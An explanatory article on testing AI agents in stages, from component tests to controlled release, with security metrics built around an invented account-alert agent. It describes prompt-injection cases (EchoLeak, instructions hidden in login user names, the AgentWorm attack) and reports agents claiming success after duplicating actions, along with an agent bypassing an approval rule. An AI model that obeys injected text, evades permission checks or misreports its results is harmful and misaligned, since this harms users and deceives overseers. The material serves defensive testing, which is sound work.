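# Testing AI agents in stages, from single components to limited live use, and judging them by security outcomes

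## Why agents that can act are tested in stages

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, and chooses those steps itself. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which is a request for software outside the model to read something (search a log, open a document) or change something (send an email, delete a record). A surrounding program runs the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions.

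An agent's tool calls act on real systems, so a mistake can delete data, leak secrets or lock people out of their accounts. Developers therefore test agents in stages, which differ in which inputs, tools and effects are real. At first the agent gets invented inputs and harmless copies of its tools. Later it gets real inputs. Its operators let it change real systems only at the end, a few kinds of action at a time. To move to the next stage, the agent must meet a set of written conditions called a gate.

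AI agents increasingly take actions as well as look up information. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Tools that modify something rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These shares are rough because Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone went on to call the tool.

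### Reading, proposing and executing

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run networks and IT systems, divide an agent's tools into three sets:

T = T_read ∪ T_propose ∪ T_execute

Read tools retrieve evidence. Propose tools produce a report, a plan or a draft change for someone else to apply. Execute tools apply the change to a working system. In this scheme, an agent becomes operationally autonomous once it has at least one execute tool, meaning that T_execute is not empty. From then on, the scheme requires checks before each action, gradual rollout and a way to undo changes.

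The software around the model determines whether an output is a proposal or an action. For example, "end this session" is a proposal if it goes to an analyst's queue, but an action if a program carries it out.

An agent that cannot change records can still be used to steal private data if it can read that data and some of its output reaches a place the attacker can watch. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. This was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency NIST published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, accordingly includes a grid with one axis for permission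 (read-only, constrained write, write) and another for whether the agent's surroundings are trusted. A read-only agent that reads the open web falls in a different cell from one that searches a company's own documents.

### An example: the account-alert agent

Take an invented company whose security team runs an agent on account alerts, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a burst of wrong passwords. The agent reads 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real attacks. It can close an alert, end a login session or disable an account. It proposes ending a session 20 times a day. (One attack can involve several open sessions, so that figure need not match the number of attacks.)

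The three actions go wrong in different ways. If the agent ends an innocent employee's session, the employee has to log in again and may lose some unsaved work. If it disables the wrong account, someone cannot work until an administrator restores it, and if the account belongs to an administrator or runs the payroll, the mistake affects many people. If it wrongly closes an alert, no user notices, but an intruder remains inside with nobody looking. The alerts also contain text that outsiders can write, such as the user name in a failed login, so an attacker can hide instructions there.

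### Why one test score cannot justify live authority

If 10 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, an agent that closes them all is 99% accurate but misses every attack. A better measure solves this problem. A harder problem is that any score is specific to the setup in which it was measured.

Suppose the alert model wrongly classifies a finance director's login as an attack. If it only writes summaries, an analyst reads a misleading paragraph. If it drafts actions for approval, the analyst may catch the mistake, or may approve the action without checking it properly at the end of a long shift. If it can disable accounts by itself, it locks the director out. Stein argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm. Qi and colleagues extend this point to logging and approval procedures, arguing that the same model carries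 a different risk when those procedures change.

Attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, can differ widely between types of work. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success overall, but the chance was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. Someone who relied only on the overall figure would underestimate the risk to a screen-operating agent about fourfold.

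Those attacks were fixed. In a second test, on coding alone, Gray Swan used an attack program it had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. The program made 200 attempts at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Detectors that inspect tool results for planted instructions reduced these figures to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that few real attackers have the advantages this one had. Even so, anyone who quotes a success rate for "Fable 5.1 in coding" needs to specify the attacker and the defences.

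The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, also affects security. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, an always-on agent with access to its user's files and credentials, and on two related platforms. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 70% of the time before hardening and 22% of the time on SeClaw, a version with extra defences. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate stayed near 22% on every platform. Part of SeClaw's advantage came from leaving out features, so its users give up some functions for that safety.

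*EvoRiskBench* (2026) also reports that a harness's effect depends on the model, and it recommends evaluating the two together. Across nine combinations of model and harness, 1,517 of 4,050 attacks succeeded (37.46%). Average success rates differed by 54.37 percentage points between models but by only 5.41 between harnesses. The small gap between harnesses is consistent with this dependence because it is averaged over models, which can hide a harness that helps one model greatly and another hardly at all, the pattern Niu and colleagues found. A new model, prompt, tool or permission therefore makes a new system, to which old results only partly apply.

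### The sequence of stages

| Stage | Inputs | Tools | Effects | What can come to harm | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test: one part alone | Written by testers | One real part; stand-ins for the rest | None outside the test | Test data | Whether a tool interface, permission rule or classifier does what its specification requires |
| Workflow test: the whole agent on a complete task | Invented or adapted cases | Working copies in an isolated environment | Real only inside that environment | The copies; outside systems if the isolation fails | Whether the agent's steps add up to the right end state |
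| Adversarial test: someone tries to make the agent cause harm | Hostile material mixed with ordinary cases | Working copies in an isolated environment | Real only inside that environment | The copies; outside systems if the isolation fails | Which attacks work, and how often, for an attacker of stated skill and persistence |
| Replay: a new version runs on recorded production inputs | Real but past | Recorded or simulated responses | None | The privacy of people in the records | How the new version's choices differ from those on record |
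| Shadow run: the agent runs on live inputs and its actions stay on paper | Real and current | Real read tools; execute tools switched off | None intended; reading still puts load on live systems | Privacy; systems that the extra queries slow down | What the agent would do with today's cases, including kinds nobody thought to test |
| Controlled release: a few named actions for a limited set of cases | Real and current | Real read tools and the named execute tools | Real, within set limits | Users and systems inside those limits | What happens after the agent acts |

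Replay and controlled release differ in kind from the stages before them. Replay brings real people's data into the test, so the testers' own storage needs protection too. In controlled release, the agent's decisions start to affect other people, and no earlier stage can show how they will respond. In a shadow run, the account-alert agent may propose ending 20 sessions, but none are ended, so nobody calls the help desk and no intruder logs straight back in with the stolen password. The gate before controlled release therefore needs the most evidence, along with proof that someone can stop the agent and undo what it did.

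### Where the stages come from

Shadow runs and gradual releases are older than language-model agents. Software teams have long used canary releases, which send a small share of traffic to a new version first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book on systems that learn by trial and error, sets out a typical path: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode beside the existing controller, a limited canary, and full deployment only after the team has tested rollback and monitoring. According to Qi and colleagues, developers of self-driving cars similarly move from closed courses to shadow driving to a restricted set of road conditions.

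This tradition suits agents imperfectly. A canary with 1% of traffic limits how many cases a bad version can touch, which works well when every failure does about the same harm, but it doesn't limit the damage in any one case. One per cent of the company's alerts is 10 a day, and in one of those the agent could disable the administrator's account. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the distinction according to the agent's tools: splitting traffic may suffice for an agent that only reads and summarises, while shadow mode or human approval may suit one that can modify records. It adds that the agent should not change itself during a canary, since the version on trial would then no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

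*MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that choose how to route a task, limits exposure by type of task. Its protocol starts with replay, followed by shadow mode. The program then handles only low-risk tasks, with a fixed fallback and a human to escalate to. The final stage is a randomised comparison, if the organisation allows one. This model is better for an agent whose actions carry different risks, because the company could let it end sessions long before letting it disable accounts, whatever share of alerts each action covers.

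### Two published pipelines

Qi and colleagues give a detailed pipeline and a shorter table of release gates, which differ slightly. The pipeline has seven stages: replay of known failures, simulation, sandboxed tool use, attacks by automated tools and people, shadow mode, canary, and monitoring in production. The table groups these into three tiers. Tier 0 is offline replay, Tier 1 covers simulation, sandbox and attacks, and Tier 2 covers "shadow mode or limited traffic live deployment". Read literally, this means a team could move from the sandbox to live traffic without using shadow mode. The two halves of Tier 2 also require different evidence. Automatic rollback is one of the tier's conditions, but in shadow mode the agent's actions are off, so there are no effects to undo. The longer pipeline is the safer guide because it keeps shadow mode and canary separate.

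Their replay comes first because it uses known failures, which a team can run after every edit. Replaying ordinary production traffic has to wait until there is traffic to record.

*AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a simpler scheme, a pyramid with four layers. Unit tests check single components, using pre-written model responses where necessary. Integration tests connect the agent to real endpoints in a staging environment, a copy of the production set-up. End-to-end tests cover complete workflows and grade the meaning of outputs instead of their exact wording. At the top, shadow tests send a copy of live traffic to the new version and compare its outputs with the current version's. AWS wants the full suite to run on every code change, and a failure at any layer to block deployment.

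The pyramid has no layer for attacks, although AWS lists neglecting adversarial inputs as a common mistake. It also stops before controlled release. The companion page, AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks*, does recommend rehearsed rollback and approvals in proportion to risk, but it presents them as rules for managing releases. A team could therefore complete all four layers without ever watching the agent take a real action under limits.

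AWS's description of shadow testing needs to be stricter for agents that can act. It specifies that users do not receive the new version's responses. That is enough for a chatbot, but an agent may already have ended the session by the time its response is discarded. On mirrored traffic, the old and new versions could also both act on the same alert. Qi and colleagues define shadow mode more strictly, as a run on real inputs that blocks external writes and irreversible actions.

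### What teams reported doing

Practice in 2025 looked little like either pipeline. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, keeping 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. They conclude that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but that figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices (52% also chose grading by another language model), so it counts all teams that use human evaluation, whether or not they rely on it most. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and comparisons between live versions.

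These teams relied on restricted authority rather than staged evidence. One incident-response agent could only write bug reports for engineers. Another recommended actions that engineers then carried out. Interviewed teams told Pan and colleagues that they put output quality ahead of security and relied on designs such as read-only access to keep the agent safe. This is reasonable while the agent stays within those limits, but it yields little evidence about what would happen beyond them. Bilal and colleagues found a similar gap in the research literature, with fairly strong evidence for read-only assistance but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act without supervision.

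The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks and the Americas, and it is a year old in a fast-moving field. Anthropic's February 2026 study provides a second source of evidence, based on 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified each call on its own, without the surrounding context, and all the calls come from one provider's models. Human involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. A team that relies on approval alone will have the least human involvement on its longest tasks, so it needs evidence about the agent's behaviour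 before it lets those tasks run.

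## Choosing security outcomes and setting pass marks

A security outcome is an event that matters to security, such as an unauthorised change, a leak, a missed attack or a completed recovery. Gates should count these events because a finished task shows little about how the agent finished it. For example, an agent might stop an intruder by shutting down the company's login server. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work and point out that success on the final task does not show whether the agent stayed within scope or respected its tools' permissions.

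### From assets to countable outcomes

GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* advises teams to begin with the decision that a trial is meant to support. "Evaluate the agent" is too broad a goal. For the account-alert agent, a usable question would be whether it may end ordinary employees' login sessions without asking anyone. That question identifies the action and the people it affects, so the team can work out what might go wrong.

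The next step is to list the assets at stake and ask how each could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Qi and colleagues do this for each part of an agent system: its inputs, memory, tools, communications and supply chain. The assets they list under tools include access keys and databases. The matching threats include data theft through tool calls, unauthorised actions and a flood of calls that overwhelms a service.

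To turn a feared event into a countable outcome, the team specifies which record would reveal it and which total to divide by. The record should come from the affected system, since an agent that misunderstood its task may also misreport the result. For the account-alert agent, the list might begin like this:

| Asset | Feared event | Countable outcome | Divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind employees' accounts | An intruder stays inside | A real attack whose alert the agent closed | Real attacks |
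| Employees' access to their work | The agent locks out innocent people | An ended session or disabled account with no attack under way | Innocent alerts |
| Administrator and payroll accounts | One mistake stops many people from working | The agent disables one of these accounts without approval | All alerts |
| Alert records | Private data reaches an outsider | A record leaves the company's systems | All alerts |

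The first row's denominator is the number of real attacks because dividing by all alerts would hide missed attacks, as the 99% accuracy score did for the agent that closed every alert.

### Five events that one score can blur

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in the user name of a failed login, telling the agent to disable a colleague's account. The agent may recognise the attack, and it may refuse the instruction. If it tries to comply, software outside the model may block the action. If nothing blocks it, the colleague suffers harm, which someone may later repair.

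Recognition and refusal can each occur without the other. An agent can remark that a user name looks suspicious and then follow the instruction it contains. It can also miss the attack but refuse because the colleague's account has nothing to do with the alert.

Now take 100 such attacks, with invented results. The agent refuses 85 times and tries to disable the account 15 times. A permission rule forbids it to disable administrators' accounts, which stops 12 of those attempts. Three employees lose access. The help desk restores two of them within the hour, and the third loses a day's work. A report could give the attack success rate as 15%, 3% or 1%, depending on whether the team counts attempts, harm or lasting harm. A formula connects these figures:

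lasting harm rate = a × (1 − b) × (1 − r)

Here, a is the share of attacks in which the agent attempts the harmful action, b is the share of attempts that outside software blocks, and r is the share of harmful results that someone repairs. In the example, 0.15 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.01, or 1%.

An attack can also fail by luck. In July 2025 an attacker inserted destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant. The malicious code did not run because it contained a syntax error. A team that counts only harm would record this as a success for its defences, although none of them had worked. Testers therefore need to record separately any attack that failed without a control stopping it.

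### Which results hold up when the model is misled

The Amazon case comes from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which analyzes how hidden instructions in a model or its memory could later cause damage. Matsuoka argues that tests should report recognition, refusal, outside blocking and recovery separately, and that only the last two remain reliable when an attacker has compromised the model or the material it works from.

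Recognition and refusal both depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker who controls that judgement can remove both. A permission check in separate software is simpler because it only has to determine whether policy allows this operation on this target, not whether a piece of text is hostile. The model cannot change the result by arguing for the operation. Similarly, a backup that the agent cannot alter survives whatever the agent does.

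In the formula, a compromised model can raise *a* to 1 without changing *b* or *r*. Suppose 80 of the 100 attacks target administrators' accounts. The permission rule still blocks those 80, so harm rises from three cases to 20. A different agent might refuse 97 attacks and have no outside rule. It would also begin with three harmful cases, but if an attacker defeated its refusals, all 100 attacks would cause harm. The original test would not reveal this difference because both agents have a 3% harm rate in it.

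Experiments with AgentWorm, an attack that spreads between OpenClaw agents, support the argument. Matsuoka recounts that the most specific written warning in the agent's instructions cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%, while isolating the agent from its host's configuration files reduced complete infections to zero in the tested setups. Blocking an action may stop only part of an attack. Some filters stopped the harmful command but left the malicious instructions in the agent's startup file, where they could still spread to other agents.

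Matsuoka's argument depends on conditions that a team has to check. Every route to a tool, including command shells, background jobs and automatic retries, must pass through the permission software. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets does not count as blocking from outside the model. Recovery depends on keeping backups, and the credentials for managing them, out of the agent's reach.

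Even when those conditions hold, some harm still occurs. The company wants the account-alert agent to close alerts, so a permission check will let it close the alert for a real attack. Recovery cannot undo a leak, because nobody can make the data secret again. Tight controls may also prevent useful work. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data from steering the agent's actions, completed 67% of the tasks in the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo with its security property intact.

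Refusal rates therefore still matter for actions that outside rules have to allow. They also help a team compare models, notice when an update has made an agent easier to mislead, and estimate how often the outside controls will have to stop an attack. Matsuoka cites a NIST evaluation that counted malicious attempts even when the tools blocked them. DeepSeek R1-0528, a model from 2025, tried to send out credentials in 37% of the applicable runs, against an average of 4% for the tested versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Outside controls would therefore have to stop DeepSeek R1-0528 far more often than the other models. The attacks were not tailored to each model, so these figures do not measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

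### Measures for whole tasks and single steps

Qi and colleagues define measures at two scales, the episode and the step. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as handling an alert from arrival to closure. A step is a single action within an episode.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example for the account-alert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic event rate (CER) | Episodes with unacceptable harm ÷ all episodes | The agent disables the payroll account |
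| Constraint violation rate (CVR) | Steps that break a hard rule ÷ all steps | The agent opens a file outside its remit |
| Leakage | Number or rate of disclosures, by severity | A password appears in a ticket that outsiders can read |
| Trace coverage | Actions with a complete trace ÷ all actions | The log shows who approved each ended session |
| Alert-to-intervention latency | Time of intervention − time of alert | An operator stops the agent four minutes after a warning |

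A trace is the record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, permission checks, outputs and versions. Qi and colleagues recommend combining the results of episodes with evidence about the steps the agent took, because an agent can reach the right result by taking forbidden steps. For example, the account-alert agent might correctly end an intruder's session after reading personnel files it had no reason to open.

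The definition of catastrophic event rate leaves the team to decide which harms are "unacceptable", and the team should list them before testing. Otherwise, people who want the agent to pass will decide after the test whether a bad result counts as unacceptable.

The constraint violation rate doesn't show how many tasks went wrong. If 1,000 episodes of 20 steps each contain 10 violations among their 20,000 steps, the rate is 0.05% whether the violations occurred in 10 episodes or all in one. The share of tasks with a violation would be 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second. Qi and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the share of affected episodes and the steps and tools where the violations occurred.

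Gaps in the trace make every other count less reliable. If the trace covers 95% of actions and shows no violations, the remaining 5% could still contain some, and an attacker may prefer actions that leave no record. Average latency also omits some harm, because it is measured from the alert and so excludes harm that never raises one. The team should report how many harmful events triggered an alert alongside the time people took to respond.

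### Hard conditions and trade-offs

The agent should have to meet some requirements however well it does on other measures. Qi and colleagues set upper limits on catastrophic events, rule violations and severe leaks, and a minimum for trace coverage. Within those limits, a team can trade success rate, speed and cost against one another. Minor disclosures can have a graded limit, but an agent that leaks a password or access key should fail outright.

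GitLab makes the same distinction. An agent that fixes a security flaw by bypassing an approval rule has not completed its task, no matter how many hours it saved. GitLab's hard conditions cover permissions, human approval, audit records and the ability to stop the agent or reverse important changes. It tells teams to test these controls by requesting a forbidden action, removing information the agent needs, or triggering an operation that requires approval, and then checking that the agent stops, refuses or asks a person. It also tells teams to set thresholds before the run so that they can't adjust them to fit the results.

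The release gates in Qi and colleagues' survey apply these ideas to their three tiers:

| Tier | Conditions the agent must meet | Measures to improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0: replay of known failures | No new failures in top-priority cases; no violations in policy tests | Trace coverage; range of known failures in the test set |
| 1: simulation, sandbox and attacks | CER below a limit such as 0.1%; attack success rate below a set limit; no severe leaks | Stress-test pass rate; distribution of safety scores; speed |
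| 2: shadow mode or limited live traffic | Few anomalies, such as sudden rises in violations or refusals; automatic rollback after a violation | User feedback; rate of human intervention; cost |

The table lists trace coverage among the measures to improve, but the survey's text makes it a required minimum. A required minimum is better, since incomplete traces can hide violations and make the count too low.

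The 0.1% limit also needs care. Qi and colleagues call a catastrophic event rate below 0.1% on high-risk test cases a common rule of thumb for safety-critical work, but they name no team that uses it. If the account-alert agent had a 0.1% rate on ordinary alerts, it would cause one catastrophe a day. Its rate on ordinary alerts may well be lower than on deliberately difficult cases, but the team would have to measure the difference.

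Starting with the number of events the company could tolerate is safer. If it expects 365,000 alerts a year and could tolerate the agent wrongly disabling one administrator's account in that time, the limit is one such error per 365,000 alerts, or about 0.0003%.

### Missed attacks and wrongful containment

An agent that defends accounts can miss an attack by closing a real alert. It can also make a wrongful containment, which means ending the session or disabling the account of someone who is not under attack. A gate has to limit both errors, because an agent can avoid every wrongful containment by never acting and every missed attack by locking everyone out.

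Suppose each of the account-alert agent's 20 daily proposals to end a session concerns a different alert, and nine of those alerts are real attacks. The agent has missed one attack in 10. It has also proposed action on 11 of the 990 innocent alerts, a wrongful containment rate of 1.1%. That rate sounds low, yet 11 of the 20 people whose sessions it wants to end are innocent. The general formula for the share of containments that are justified is:

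πs ÷ [πs + (1 − π)f]

In this formula, π is the share of alerts that are real attacks, s is the share of attacks the agent contains, and f is its wrongful containment rate. With π = 0.01, s = 0.9 and f = 0.011, the formula gives about 45%.

The answer is very different if the test set has too many attacks. With 500 attacks and 500 innocent alerts, the same agent would contain 450 attacks and about six innocent users, so 99% of its containments would be justified even though the agent had not improved. A team can use a balanced test set to estimate s and f, but it needs the real share of attacks to work out what employees will experience.

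For this reason, Matsuoka calls for reporting detectors' false alarms at realistic base rates, meaning the share of cases in normal use that are real attacks. He describes a detector for prompts that copy themselves between email assistants. It caught every such prompt in its test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of other messages. In a company where one email in 10,000 carried such a prompt, it would raise about 150 false alarms for every real attack.

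The pass mark also depends on the action. Eleven unnecessary logins a day may be acceptable if the agent stops nine attacks, but 11 wrongly disabled accounts probably are not, so an agent with the same error rate for both actions could pass for ending sessions and fail for disabling accounts. To bring justified containments up to 90% while still catching nine attacks, the agent would have to cut its mistakes from 11 a day to one. Attackers may also try to provoke those mistakes. For example, someone can type wrong passwords into a colleague's account to trigger an alert and get the agent to lock the colleague out.

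### How many clean runs a limit requires

A team that sees no failures in testing still has to ask how many failures it could have missed. Let p be the chance that the agent fails in any one run, and let n be the number of independent runs. The chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

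The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Independent runs with no failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

GitLab uses the first of these cases to warn teams about small pilots. Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the true failure rate could be nearly 14%, because an agent with that failure rate would still succeed in all 20 runs about 5% of the time. For 18 successes in 20 runs, GitLab puts the true success rate between about 70% and 97%.

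To support a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, a team needs about 2,995 runs without a failure. If its plan allows one failure, it needs about 4,740 runs. The team has to set this plan before testing, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose an agent fails 14% of the time and its developers make useless fixes between batches of 20 runs. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures, so the chance that at least one of 14 batches has none is roughly 50%. A fix that works creates a new version of the agent, so the count of clean runs should restart.

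The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test, and an attacker does not choose cases at random. Thousands of clean runs on ordinary alerts provide little evidence of how the agent would handle an attacker searching for the one user name that will mislead it.

### Long tasks and repeated runs

Small risks accumulate when an agent takes many steps. If each step has a chance q of breaking a rule, and steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in k steps is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With a 0.1% chance per step, a 100-step task has about a 9.5% chance of at least one violation. To keep the risk for the whole task to 0.1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

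Jacobs, in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, reports a similar calculation about ordinary errors by the engineer Utkarsh Kanwat. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. This can be too pessimistic when agents correct their mistakes, but it is less so for security violations, because an agent cannot take back a password it has already sent to an outsider.

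Steps in the same task are seldom fully independent, and the more violations cluster in a few tasks, the fewer tasks contain one. With an average rate of 0.1% per step, the share of 100-step tasks with at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Counting those tasks directly avoids having to guess how violations cluster.

A related problem is that repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent. In an invented example in GitLab's guide, a team takes 30 past failures in its software build process and runs an agent on each three times. No run violates a hard condition, and the guide concludes that the true violation rate is probably below about 3%. This treats all 90 runs as independent, but runs that begin with the same log and the same faulty code are likely to end alike. If the three runs of each case always matched, the team would have only 30 independent results, and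 the bound would be 9.5%.

A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With three runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 90 runs count as about 45 independent runs, which gives a bound of 6.4%. Repeated runs still show whether an agent behaves consistently on one case, but a team learns more about the range of cases the agent will meet by testing new scenarios.

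### What averages hide

The same GitLab example shows why results should be separated by type of task. Reviewers accepted 64 of the agent's 90 proposed fixes (71%). They accepted 27 of 30 fixes for configuration errors (90%), 22 of 30 for unreliable tests (73%), and 15 of 30 for permission problems (50%). The team had set thresholds of 85%, 70% and 85% respectively, so it let the agent prepare fixes for the first two groups and limited it to recommendations on permissions, where a wrong fix can do serious harm.

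Even the two passes are weaker evidence than they appear. If all the runs were independent, 27 successes in 30 would be consistent with a true success rate of about 74% to 97%, and 22 in 30 with a rate of about 56% to 86%. Both ranges extend well below the thresholds. This evidence may be enough if a developer still reviews the agent's work, but it would be a poor basis for letting the agent apply fixes itself.

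Qi and colleagues advise against averaging results from ordinary cases with results from stress tests. If an agent passes all 9,900 ordinary cases but fails 20 of 100 attack cases, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, even though one attack in five succeeds.

An average can also hide how severe errors are. For example, two agents might each handle 1,000 alerts. One wrongly ends 100 sessions, and each error loses 10 minutes of work. The other makes a single error, which locks the payroll account for 1,000 minutes. Both cause an average loss of one minute per alert. Qi and colleagues recommend measures of tail risk, which cover only the worst results. Across the worst 1% of alerts, the average loss is 10 minutes for the first agent and 100 minutes for the second.

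Some limits are too strict to test with any practical number of runs. To support the limit of one wrongly disabled administrator's account in 365,000 alerts, the team would need about 1.1 million independent clean runs, equivalent to three years of the company's alerts. A better option is to have the account-disabling tool reject every request involving an administrator's account. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, so the team can test whether it covers every kind of administrator account and every route to the tool, instead of waiting for a rare failure to appear by chance.

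## Testing tools, permissions and graders one at a time

A team can test the rule that protects administrators' accounts by sending it a request and comparing the result with what the policy requires, without running the model. Component tests like this run quickly, and a failure shows which part needs fixing. Each test needs an input, an expected result and the security outcome that a defect would cause, so the team can decide which failures should stop a release.

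### Tool interfaces

Every later result depends on the tools doing what their descriptions promise, so testers begin there. For the account-alert agent, they can send requests straight to each tool, using test accounts:

| Input | Expected result | What a defect could cause |
|---|---|---|
| A valid request to end one session | That session ends and no other does | An intruder stays logged in, or the wrong employee loses work |
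| A request with a wildcard in place of the account number | The tool rejects it and changes nothing | The tool disables every account that matches |
| A valid request with an extra field, "override_limit: true" | The tool rejects it and changes nothing | An attacker who steers the agent switches off a limit |
| A request to disable an account, whose reply never arrives | The account's history shows one change, even after a retry | A late copy of the request locks the employee out again after the help desk has restored the account |
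| The same request delivered twice | The account's history shows one change | The same repeated lockout, with no error to warn anyone |

The extra field comes from an example in *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), in which an attacker gets a banking agent to exceed its transfer limit.

Timeouts are harder to test than bad input because the tool may have acted even though the agent received no reply. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built six simulated services, injected 12 kinds of fault and counted duplicate actions in a ledger of what the services had done. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they looked up the result before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, the agents tried again, and 56% of episodes ended with a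 duplicate. When the network delivered a single request twice, 74% did. A tester who simulates only lost replies would see almost no duplicates from a careful model and would miss those caused by delayed requests or double delivery.

Waiting before a retry helps only if the wait is longer than the delay. In Li's main experiment, late requests took effect after 90 seconds, and all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating one still produced a duplicate. An idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action, is more dependable. A service that supports keys carries out each labelled action at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. When every tool accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made a new key for the retry. Agents reported success in 90% of the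 episodes in which they duplicated an action, which is another reason to count duplicates in the affected system.

The way software builds the key needs testing too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time window. A retry that falls into the next window would get a new key, so the action could happen twice. If an agent deliberately made the same request twice in one window, both requests would share a key and the second would do nothing.

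The wording of a description can change which option a model chooses. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) offered models a valid key for a retry and an irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant key was described as an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. A team that edits a tool's description should therefore rerun these tests with its own model.

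### Permission rules

The input to a permission test is a request, the identity behind it and the route it takes to the tool. The expected result is to allow the request, refuse it or ask a person. Suppose the account-alert agent may end ordinary employees' sessions but may never disable an administrator's account:

| Request | Expected result | What a defect could cause |
|---|---|---|
| End an ordinary employee's session | Allow | An intruder stays connected because the agent cannot act |
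| Disable an administrator's account, using its account number | Refuse | One mistake stops many people from working |
| Disable the same account, using an email alias | Refuse | A second name gets the request past the rule |
| Disable a group that contains the account | Refuse | A bulk request reaches a protected account |
| Disable the account from a command shell or background job | Refuse | The rule guards one tool and leaves another route open |
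| Retry an old request after the employee has become an administrator | Refuse | An outdated permission locks out an administrator |

After each refusal, the tester should also inspect the account, since one route may refuse the request while another carries it out.

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It cites a study of the coding agent Claude Code in which tools with different checks could produce equivalent effects. Yu tested for this problem by sending ten cases through five routes, and the decisions matched the expected ones on every route. The test compared only decisions, so it could not reveal a tool with hidden side effects or a policy that was wrong to begin with. In another experiment, the system blocked an unauthorised action by a subordinate agent when its protections were on, and the action went through when they were off.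 The second run was a useful control, because the first alone could not show whether the protections had stopped the action or the attack had never worked.

Fixed rules give the same answer every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that the answer can be wrong. It recommends three kinds of test. Rule-coverage tests check that the test cases exercise every rule. In mutation tests, the team breaks a rule on purpose, for example by deleting the line about payroll accounts, and checks that at least one test then fails. The third kind uses scenarios written by someone other than the rules' author, because an author who forgot about email aliases will probably forget to test them. If a model makes the permission decision, as Claude Code's action classifier does, the team also has to measure how often it is wrong.

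### Retrieval and memory

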